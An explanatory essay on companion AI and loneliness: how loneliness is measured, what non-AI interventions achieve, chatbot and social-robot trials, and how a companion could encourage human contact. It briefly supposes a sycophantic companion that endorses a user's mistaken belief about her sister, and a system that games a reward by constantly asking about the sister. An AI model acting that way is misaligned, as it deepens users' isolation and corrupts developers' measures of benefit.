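A system trained on Ruth's stress readings might learn to discourage calls with her sister. A developer who trains for human connection wants those calls to continue and Ruth to find them worthwhile. The developer can draw on decades of trials of ways to reduce loneliness without AI, but also needs a way to tell whether Ruth's relationships have improved.

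### Measuring connection

Researchers most often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. According to *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*, the third version has 20 questions about how often a person has feelings such as a lack of companionship. Each answer scores from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 20 to 80. A short form, which PsyToolkit reproduces, asks only how often people feel they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others, with totals from 3 to 9.

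*An Awareness, Courage, and Love Online Group Intervention for Chinese Older Adults* lists the six statements in the short De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale. Three describe a general sense of emptiness, missing having people around, and often feeling rejected. The other three are about having enough people to lean on, to count on completely, and to feel close to. Each answer that suggests loneliness, including "more or less," adds one point, and a total of 2 or more out of 6 usually counts as lonely.

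The two short scales could give different results for the contented man who sees nobody. He doesn't feel empty or rejected and misses no one, but he would truthfully say that he has nobody to lean on, count on or feel close to. That gives him 3 points on the De Jong Gierveld scale, enough to be classified as lonely, but he could get the lowest possible score on the three UCLA questions.

Researchers often measure social isolation with the Lubben Social Network Scale. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* gives the six questions of its short form. Three cover how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and could talk to about private matters. The other three cover the same for friends. Each answer scores from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more people. A total below 12 out of 30 indicates isolation,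 which *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains as having, on average, fewer than two people available for each of these things. The scale would miss the drop in Ruth's calls with her sister from three hours a week to two, because she still hears from her sister every month.

A contact diary would show the change. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which 134 students carried a watch that beeped nine times a day for a week. At each beep they wrote down their mood and, if they were with someone, how the interaction was going. Diaries can also record hours spent with others in person, though few people will keep one for a year.

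A developer can observe only some of this without asking. With Ruth's permission, an app could read her phone's call log. Her location might show that she spent two hours at a community center, but not whether she spoke to anyone there. No log records whom she could call on for help. The app could also use what Ruth mentions in her chats, but a system rewarded when she mentions her sister could earn the reward by constantly asking about the sister.

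### What has worked without AI

Masi and colleagues pooled 50 studies of programs meant to reduce loneliness and sorted the programs into four strategies. Some taught social skills, such as how to hold a conversation or cope with a silence. Others provided support, such as regular visits or a bereavement group. A third group gave people more chances to meet, for instance by starting a choir. The rest tried to correct mistaken thoughts about other people, usually through cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to treat an automatic negative thought as a hypothesis to test.

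The programs seemed to work less well in randomized trials than in other studies. Loneliness fell by 0.37 standard deviations in studies that measured one group before and after, by 0.46 in studies that compared groups without randomizing, and by only 0.20 in the 20 randomized trials. People tend to join a program when they are unusually lonely, and many of them would have improved anyway. Volunteers may also be more outgoing than people who don't join. Both problems apply to the New York pilot in which 94% of ElliQ's users reported feeling less lonely.

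The average effect in the randomized trials amounts to a drop of 1.6 points on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, from 41.2 to 39.6. Healthy older people living at home averaged 31.5 in an earlier survey, so the typical participant improved a little but was still lonely.

A much larger review, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), has since found bigger effects. It covers 280 studies, including 122 randomized trials in which loneliness fell by 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.39 to 0.60). That would be about 4 points on the UCLA scale if scores varied as much as in the older trials. Effects measured one to six months after the programs ended were about as large. The blogger danvers gives the review's results for each strategy in *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*. In the table, negative numbers mean less loneliness.

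| Strategy | Masi and colleagues: randomized trials (number) | danvers, on the 280-study review (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting thoughts; in the newer review, any psychological therapy | −0.60 (4) | −0.59 (48) |
| More contact | −0.06 (2) | −0.46 (22) |
| Social skills | +0.02 (2) | −0.42 (24) |
| Social support | −0.16 (12) | −0.32 (36) |

The psychological approach ranks first in both columns, but its lead is much smaller in the newer one, where the intervals for therapy and for more contact overlap widely. Masi and colleagues had only two trials of contact and two of skills training, too few to show that either fails. They had also predicted that correcting thoughts would work best. One of them, John Cacioppo, had helped develop the theory behind that prediction, and he argued in UChicago Medicine's *Meet the newest health risk* that providing company matters less than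 changing how lonely people perceive and act toward others. *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people* criticizes the 2011 analysis for a narrow search and for pooling groups as different as schoolchildren, homeless youths and the elderly.

Other recent reviews mostly agree about which approaches help. Blodgett et al. (2025), in *What works to reduce loneliness*, rank psychological therapy and structured social activities highest for adults of all ages. For programs that reach older people by phone or online, *The effectiveness of remote delivered intervention for loneliness reduction in older adults* reports effects on loneliness of −1.04 for correcting thoughts, −0.47 for support and −0.13 for contact. The first two figures each come from only three studies, and the third could easily be chance.

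The reviews agree much less about the size of the benefits. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* pools 16 randomized trials and finds that loneliness fell by 0.65 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.26. About 91% of the variation in the trials' results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average describes few of them. One trial reported an effect of 8.81 standard deviations. Given the spread of scores that Masi and colleagues found, that would be 71 points on the UCLA loneliness scale, more than its full range of 60.

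The estimated effect of a program can depend as much on the statistical model as on the program itself. For seven studies of older adults, *The Role of Psychological Interventions in the Mental Health* estimates an effect of −0.11 assuming that all of them measure one true effect, and −1.08 assuming that the true effect varies from study to study. The second assumption is more plausible here, but it gives more weight to small studies, which are more likely to produce extreme results. Trials of CBT alone are somewhat more consistent. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* pools seven of them and finds an effect of −0.46, though single trials range from almost no effect to −0.99.

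Another problem with nearly all these trials is that participants rated their own loneliness and knew which group they were in. Mainly for these reasons, Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, judged all 24 of the randomized trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. Someone who has spent eight weeks with a kind therapist may report less loneliness partly out of gratitude. The 280-study review likewise reports low or very low confidence in its estimates.

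A comparison between two kinds of attention is less open to this objection. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes a randomized trial that gave homebound older adults either weekly social video calls or behavioral activation. In behavioral activation, people set goals for seeing or contacting others and plan how to overcome obstacles, including their own expectations. Both groups received company, but the behavioral activation group ended up less lonely, less depressed and more socially connected. The helper needn't be a therapist. Psychiatric News' *Brief Lay-Delivered Phone Interventions Can Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* describes a trial of 1,151 people in Hong Kong, in which trained lay counselors delivered behavioral activation and other programs in eight half-hour phone sessions.

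### How loneliness maintains itself

Masi and colleagues compare loneliness to hunger because it is unpleasant and prompts people to relieve it. A woman who misses her husband while he is away feels better when he comes home. Most loneliness passes like this, but for some people the feeling makes it harder to have the contact that would end it.

Suppose Ruth leaves her sister a message on Tuesday and hears nothing by Thursday. If Ruth isn't lonely, she may assume her sister is busy. Lonely people watch more closely for signs of rejection and are more likely to expect it, so if Ruth is lonely, she may conclude her sister is tired of her. When they next speak, Ruth is curt. Her sister, puzzled, keeps the call short, and Ruth takes this as proof. She stops leaving messages, so nothing can correct her belief. *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness* adds that some chronically lonely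 people believe they deserve to be lonely, which gives them another reason not to reach out.

Several studies support parts of this account. Lonelier students in the diary study had worse moods and worse interactions, and each predicted the other later. Bad interactions also affected mood for longer than good ones did. When researchers used hypnosis to make people feel lonely, the participants also became more anxious and angry and rated their own social skills lower. Their social lives hadn't changed, so worse luck with other people can't explain these effects. Among more than 6,000 people in the Framingham Heart Study, lonely people drifted toward the edges of their social networks over the years, and people close to them grew lonelier too. This last result is weaker evidence that loneliness spreads between people, because friends often share circumstances, such as living in a declining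 town.

A CBT therapist would try to change how Ruth interprets her sister's silence by asking what else could explain it and how she could find out. He would also have her look for signs that people do care about her, which *Contributions of loneliness to cognitive impairment and dementia in older adults* describes as a standard part of the therapy. This doesn't always work. Bergsträsser and colleagues describe a Spanish program for older women that combined conversation with retraining in how they explained other people's behavior. Loneliness rose slightly in both that group and the comparison group.

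### Why more contact can disappoint

A program that provides company treats isolation, but many lonely people aren't isolated. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, reports a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely, isolated or both. Only around 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious shortage of contacts. According to WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), people aged 13 to 29 are the loneliest, although most of them presumably see others every day at school or work.

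Isolation and loneliness can therefore change independently. Someone who joins a lunch club but gets to know nobody there is less isolated but may be just as lonely. Making up with an old friend may greatly reduce loneliness while adding hardly any contact, since the quality of people's relationships predicts loneliness better than the number does. Bringing lonely people together has a further difficulty because, as Masi and colleagues point out, they are not very appealing to one another as friends if they all expect rejection.

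Contact had better results in the newer review, which suggests that the kind of contact matters. The review's examples include choirs, art programs and community groups, where people meet repeatedly and have an activity to focus on instead of what the others think of them. Bergsträsser and colleagues found that in-person programs, especially group ones, tended to do better than technological ones. A developer who wants to reduce loneliness should probably value Ruth's place in a choir more than the same number of hours spent on various phone calls.

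### A companion that always agrees

If Ruth tells her companion system that her sister is tired of her, a sycophantic system replies that this must hurt, that she deserves better, and that it will always be there for her. Ruth feels understood and gives the reply a thumbs-up. But on the account above, this is close to the worst thing the system could do, because it treats her guess about her sister as a fact and lets her turn to the system for comfort instead of finding out whether she is right.

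Even a system that never comments on her sister could have a milder version of the effect. If loneliness prompts people to seek company, a system that relieves it may make them less likely to do so. She also learns nothing from her evening chats about how people will treat her, because the system never gets bored or forgets to call back.

Contradicting Ruth would be no better, because the system has heard only her side and her sister may really be tired of her. A therapist doesn't tell a client that her fears are false, and a companion system has even less basis for doing so. It can acknowledge that the silence hurts without claiming to know what it means.

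### What a companion trained toward connection would do

These findings suggest a sequence of behaviors, which a system could spread over several conversations.

1. **Notice an opening.** Ruth mentions in passing that her sister has a knee operation on Thursday. The system asks about the operation before returning to the garden. Birthdays, invitations and old friends' names are openings too.
2. **Suggest a contact.** The system proposes one small, specific step, such as phoning on Friday to ask how the operation went, and asks whether anything might stop her. It doesn't tell her to get out more.
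3. **Rehearse it.** Ruth says that her sister won't want to hear from her. The system asks why she thinks so and what else could explain the unanswered message. Then it helps her work out how to begin the call, and what she'll do if it goes badly.
4. **Follow up.** On Saturday it asks how the call went. If Ruth says "fine, but she was only being polite," it asks what her sister actually said. If she didn't call, it asks what got in the way and suggests something easier, such as a card.
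5. **Step back.** Once the sisters are talking regularly again, the system stops prompting. If Ruth has good news, it might ask whether she has told her sister yet. It lets a chat end when she has somewhere to be.

The second and third steps borrow most from behavioral activation and CBT. Sometimes the system can also provide the means of contact. Bennett describes Richard, a man in his sixties living alone, who used an Amazon Echo in a study to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) lists helping people contact their families and alerting a caregiver or professional among the things such systems could do for older people who have just left the hospital. Rehearsal can't replace such an alert if Ruth is ill or in danger.

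The evidence for this sequence comes from programs that people ran, and a chatbot may not get the same results. In the 280-study review, group programs reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations and individual ones by 0.31. A companion system works with one person at a time, so it may do more good by helping Ruth join a group and get through the awkward first two meetings than by acting as her therapist. Developers can have raters check transcripts for each of these behaviors months before anyone knows whether Ruth is less lonely.

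### People with nobody to call

Some users have nobody to call. WHO estimates that up to a third of older adults are socially isolated, and repeatedly asking such a person whom they could phone will mostly remind them that they have no one. The system should find this out early and change what it suggests. It could suggest a weekly class or a befriending service, since neither requires existing friends, though support of the befriending kind has the smallest average effect in the newer review. In one study that Bergsträsser and colleagues include, older members of faith communities became less lonely after nursing students wrote them letters.

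His obstacle may also have little to do with other people. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* finds no program that works best for everyone, and argues that a program is more likely to help if it addresses whatever is keeping that person from company. If the man stopped going out because he can't follow conversation in a noisy room, he should see an audiologist before he joins a choir. If he is housebound and has outlived his friends, the companion system may provide much of his company, and it would be cruel to withhold it to make him seek people he can't reach.

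### Families who do harm

Suppose Ruth, who uses a companion AI, has a son who bullies her. If the AI is rewarded for the number of calls she makes, her calls to him would count as successes. Holt-Lunstad, Layton and colleagues (2022), in *Science into Practice*, warn that negative relationships carry greater health risks, and that programs that ignore this may do harm. The obvious solution is for the AI to ask Ruth how she feels after seeing someone before encouraging her to see that person more often.

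The theory of loneliness poses a problem for that reply. If lonely people tend to see rejection where there is none, a system trained to question Ruth's view of her sister will also question an abused woman's view of her husband, and could talk her out of a correct belief that protects her.

The system can reduce this risk by asking what the other person did before discussing what it meant. An unanswered message has many innocent explanations, while threats, violence and control over someone's money do not. When the answer is unclear, the system should suggest somebody else. Wrongly steering Ruth back to a violent brother could get her hurt, whereas if it wrongly steers her away from a decent brother and toward a friend, she may lose something but still has company.

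### Those who prefer solitude

Masi and colleagues acknowledge that a person can be socially contented while alone. Such a person is by definition not lonely, and a system that keeps urging him to join things is a nuisance. Even an objective list theorist who thinks this person is missing something needn't want a chatbot to keep reminding him of it.

People may also say that they prefer to be alone because they fear rejection. When Bang Chun-ja says that she prefers her Hyodol doll to people who might hurt her, she may be describing a considered choice or the expectation of rejection that keeps people lonely. The De Jong Gierveld scale can help distinguish these cases because its statements about feelings and about available people can be scored separately. Someone who has nobody to lean on but feels neither empty nor rejected probably does prefer to be alone. If he often feels rejected,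 the system has a reason to ask, gently and not every week, whether he would like company if he were sure of being welcome.

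## What companion chatbots do to loneliness and human contact

People rather than chatbots delivered most of the programs known to reduce loneliness. Studies of chatbots have lasted from 15 minutes to a year, with the best results in the shortest studies and the worst in the longest. This difference may come partly from the methods, because the short studies are randomized trials, while participants in the year-long ones decided for themselves how much to chat.

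### From fifteen minutes to a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to one of several activities for 15 minutes. Some chatted with an AI companion, and others chatted with the same system while believing it was a person. The rest texted another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

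| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human partner, but that partner was a stranger who was paid to take part, and the groups were too small to show that the two were equally good. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed fewer than half of the 601 people they recruited, mainly because many had failed a confusing question about the survey. Including those people did not change the result.

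A larger experiment tested which chatbot features reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues assigned each of 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running GPT-4 but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a businesslike assistant, but did not fall with a bot that would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard and the assistant 25. The researchers attribute much of the companion's advantage to this difference.

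Answering questions about loneliness before a chat could affect people's answers afterward. In a further experiment with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked about loneliness only after the chat, and those who had used the companion still reported less loneliness than the other participants.

In a week-long version, 314 people completed a 15-minute chat every day and rated their loneliness before and after it, while a control group of 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. Chatbot users' loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Their ratings after chatting were lower than the control group's every day, although on three of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance.

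The relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, so people about to start a chat were apparently no less lonely than people who had no chatbot. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), and some of them may have found the chats unhelpful. In the version accepted by the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, the researchers claim only that AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week.

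### From two weeks to a month

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a chatbot named Sam that was designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and on day 15, the day after the chats ended, instead of minutes after each chat.

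Only students who had texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with the chatbot Sam did no more for loneliness than writing in a journal, although it left students in a less negative mood. A developer who measured only mood would have concluded that Sam was working.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Li suggests that the difference comes from the chance to give support as well as receive it, since students were more likely to offer support in return to a person. A friendly answer from a stranger may also weaken a lonely student's expectation of rejection, and meeting someone on her own campus may help too.

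The trial had about 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from Sam. A trial of that size would often fail to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the average that Masi and colleagues found in randomized trials of loneliness programs. New students are also surrounded by potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC News that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

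*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also reports no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, but this finding relies on their own judgments of cause and effect.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't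 show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier than lighter users who had started out equally lonely. They also socialized less and depended on the chatbot more. Use averaged just over five minutes a day and ranged from one minute to 28. The researchers did not randomize how long people chatted, so this pattern doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. For example, a participant who quarreled with his best friend in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for how lonely he was at the start wouldn't remove the quarrel's effect.

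The comparisons between versions of the chatbot are also less clear than they look. For a given amount of daily use, people who spoke with ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But the version affected daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal use therefore matches unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which undoes some of the randomization.

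The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so neither month-long trial shows whether users would be less lonely without the chatbot.

### A year of use

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 979 people answered all four surveys, which were four months apart. At each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

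People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the measure of isolation was a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

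The researchers asked about events such as moving house, breakups and becoming a parent, which could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. But they couldn't ask about everything that might have affected both, and they describe their analyses as exploratory. The finding that loneliness leads people to chatbots is the better supported of the two because it appeared with both measures.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. People who scored higher on any of these in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing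 a year earlier.

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, which doesn't support their conclusion that it "mainly explained" the link. On a standardized scale, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact is about −0.02, and the rest is −0.05 or −0.06. The larger part was not statistically significant, so its size is uncertain, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

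The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and use chatbots more as a result. Once the model included people's current chatbot use, their use a year earlier did not significantly improve the prediction of their wellbeing.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the second survey. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to take it, so it may have missed some heavy users who were doing well. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

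Evidence from social media is also mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit posts by companion chatbot users, before and after they started using the chatbots, with posts by similar people. Users came to express more emotion and write more about other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more grief, so bereavement may have led some of them both to use a chatbot and to write about loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

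### Taking the assistants away

An experiment can avoid self-selection by recruiting people who already use chatbots and randomly assigning some to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from other devices.

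People who gave up AI for 14 days became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt they had more social support. The gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, but the groups did not differ detectably in time spent working. Two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again, it was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. It also reported using AI less than the one-day group, so a lasting change of habit may explain some of the continued effect.

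Most of these people had not been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave it up asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. If Ruth asks an assistant why her tomato leaves are turning brown, she may get a better answer than her sister could give, but she loses a reason to phone her sister and perhaps talk about other things.

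Requests for help can't be the whole explanation, since fewer than 8% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned asking people for help or company they would have sought from AI. About 19% described seeking out more interaction in general, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The largest share, 42%, described little or no change in social life.

The effect on loneliness was small, at 0.10 standard deviations. If scores vary as much as they did in the trials that Masi and colleagues pooled, that is about 0.8 points on the 20-item UCLA scale, or half the average effect of a program designed to reduce loneliness. Mood and broader wellbeing did not detectably improve. A hedonist would therefore see little benefit in giving up ChatGPT for two weeks, but someone who values time with other people for its own sake would see some benefit.

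Participants knew which group they were in. Those in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying and may have looked for benefits because they had made a sacrifice. In the main trial, 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group did not complete the final survey, but Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. They recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most.

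Two weeks without AI may also affect people differently from living without it long term. People who suddenly lose a familiar tool have to ask other people for help, but after a few months they might go back to search engines. Even so, this is the only one of these experiments to compare existing users with and without AI, and it found an effect on both how often they saw people and how they felt.

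### Displacement, selection and relief that fades

The displacement hypothesis is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Researchers raised the same worry about the internet in the 1990s and later about social media. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence for it, because participants were randomly assigned, so the result can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to keep using AI. The experiment also suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact by being useful, even if it offers no company. The year-long Character.AI survey is consistent with displacement but can't establish it. Folk and Dunn's broader measure is evidence against a large effect, since people who increased their social use of chatbots did not go on to feel significantly less connected.

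Another explanation is that lonely people seek out chatbots. Folk and Dunn found this with both of their measures. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found a similar pattern among 1,131 Character.AI users. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, and people who gave that reason had lower wellbeing. This kind of selection would make heavy use correlate with loneliness even if chatbots had no effect. It could explain that correlation in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but not why people became less lonely after researchers randomly took their assistants away.

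A chatbot might also give real but temporary relief. De Freitas and colleagues showed that people feel less lonely just after a chat, but the daily scores suggest that this relief had mostly worn off by the next session. Similarly, Li's students had better moods but no reduction in loneliness after two weeks. Temporary relief is not harmful in itself, and Ruth may reasonably want an easier evening even if she is just as lonely the next day.

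All three explanations could be true of the same person. Suppose Ruth is lonely after a quarrel with her sister and starts chatting in the evenings. Each chat makes her feel better for an hour or two, and she feels less need to make peace. She calls less often, becomes lonelier, and chats more. This sequence is plausible, but it is pieced together from separate findings, and no study has followed all of it in the same people.

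Much of the correlation between heavy use and loneliness probably arises because lonely people are more likely to become heavy users. A randomized experiment found that AI use displaced a small amount of human contact, but its participants mostly used AI for work. An hour spent confiding in a chatbot may displace more human contact than an hour spent editing spreadsheets with one. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on people who use companion apps every night.

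### People with many ties and people with few

The effect of a companion system may depend on how many social ties its user has. Someone with few ties has little human contact to displace, so the system might help her more than someone with a large family. Psychologists call this the social compensation hypothesis. But someone with few ties may also be harmed most by losing one of them.

In the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, people with small networks had lower wellbeing overall, but among them, those who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing than those who used them less. The estimated slope works out at about 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports the opposite,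 that intense chatbot use among people with smaller networks went with poor wellbeing.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. Both interpretations fit the data, because a one-time survey can't show whether the chatbots or the friendships made the difference. The intensity scale also counted attitudes such as pride in using chatbots, so it partly measured how much people liked them.

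The advantage of intensive use disappeared among the 12% who used chatbots mainly for companionship. As a group, they had lower wellbeing than other users, and the researchers found no significant sign that the gap depended on how many friends they had. This doesn't support the hope that AI companionship makes up for a lack of friends. It also doesn't show that the companionship hurt them, since they may have sought it because they were unhappy.

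Feeling close to an AI is not good evidence that it has made up for missing friends. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded to it. The closer the bond, the more people felt it satisfied their need for care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A developer who asks users whether they feel close to the system could therefore get high scores from people who are still lonely.

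The people most likely to gain are those who have nobody available when they want company, such as someone who is housebound or awake at three in the morning. This is a reasonable inference from the short experiments, in which the chatbot did much better than doing nothing and about as well as a stranger. None of the randomized trials described here recruited people for being isolated, so the inference is untested. Ruth has more to lose because she has a sister who would answer the phone.

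Averages could hide this difference. Suppose that each week a system gives 100 housebound users an extra hour of relief, while 100 users like Ruth lose an hour with their families. A developer who looked only at average loneliness might see no change and conclude that the system was harmless. She would learn more by recording how many people each user could call on before they started using the system, then measuring loneliness and human contact separately for users with many ties and those with few.

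## What trials of social robots in elder care found

Some trials of social robots recruited people because they were isolated, which none of the randomized chatbot trials did. Others tested robots on people with dementia, many of whom couldn't have filled in a loneliness questionnaire. Whether a robot looks worthwhile depends a good deal on what researchers compare it with and which outcome they measure.

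### A robotic seal, switched on and switched off

The armband study of PARO was part of a larger trial in Queensland. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities for that trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They randomized whole facilities so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's seal. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140 residents) received PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care.

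In individual sessions three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed residents a robotic seal, read out a short script, left, and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier studies, someone had stayed to encourage residents to interact with the robot, so any benefit might have come from that person.

The assistants made a 30-minute film of each resident before the trial, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. In the two seal groups, each film covered the 15 minutes before a session and the 15-minute session. Coders measured how much of the time residents looked at the seal, talked to it, seemed pleased or angry, or were agitated. The researchers then calculated how much each measure changed between the two halves of the film. Care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, rating how often each resident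 had shown 14 kinds of agitated behavior over the previous two weeks. Total scores could range from 14 to 70.

Residents looked at PARO more than at the switched-off seal, by 0.61 standard deviations, and talked more, by 0.29. They were not detectably more likely to use it to engage with other people. Compared with usual care, residents with PARO showed more pleasure (0.20 standard deviations) and less agitation in video recordings (0.12). But PARO was not clearly better than the switched-off seal on any measure of mood or agitation, and staff ratings of agitation did not differ among the three groups.

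The week-10 figures are a better guide to mood and agitation than the main estimates, which are hard to interpret because each matches the average of the difference between groups before the trial and the difference at week 10. For pleasure, the PARO group scored 0.04 points higher than the usual-care group before the trial and 2.19 points higher at week 10, and the main estimate is 1.12. Averaging in the earlier figure makes PARO's effect on pleasure look smaller than it was at week 10. It also makes the disabled seal look better than it should. Moyle and colleagues report that residents with the disabled seal spent less time with a neutral expression than those in usual care, but nearly all of that gap existed before anyone had received a seal.

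### What the switched-off seal isolates

A resident who receives PARO, a robotic seal, gets a visitor, a break in the afternoon, and a soft toy that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. The seal also moves its flippers, opens its eyes and cries in response to her. A resident who receives a disabled PARO gets the same visit, break and soft toy, but without the movement, sounds or responses. Comparing the disabled seal with usual care shows the combined effect of the visit and the toy, and comparing PARO with the disabled seal shows what the robotics add.

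In the table, positive numbers mean more pleasure or less agitation, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Outcome at week 10 | Visit and soft toy | Robotics | Total: PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, on video | 0.99 (−0.38 to 2.36) | 1.20 (−0.65 to 3.05) | 2.19 (0.46 to 3.91) |
| Agitation, on video | 4.84 (−0.25 to 9.93) | 1.21 (−4.04 to 6.47) | 6.05 (1.44 to 10.66) |
| Agitation, rated by staff | 2.71 (−2.51 to 7.93) | 1.19 (−3.80 to 6.19) | 3.91 (−0.46 to 8.27) |

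On these estimates, the robotics account for about half of the extra pleasure and a fifth of the reduction in agitation seen on video. The intervals are wide enough that the robotics might explain none of these effects or most of them, so the trial doesn't show that a toy is as good as a robot. But if the trial had compared PARO only with usual care, researchers would have attributed to the robot effects that may come largely from a soft toy and a visitor. Moyle and colleagues did not include a group that received visits without a toy, so the trial can't separate the effect of the toy from that of the visits.

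The robotics made a much larger difference at the start. In week 1, residents with PARO showed 5.51 points more pleasure than those with the disabled seal, or 0.59 standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 points in week 5 and 1.20 in week 10, and either could have been due to chance. By week 15, PARO had left no detectable benefit. A one-week trial would have made the robotics look clearly worthwhile. Ratings of the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also declined with repeated use.

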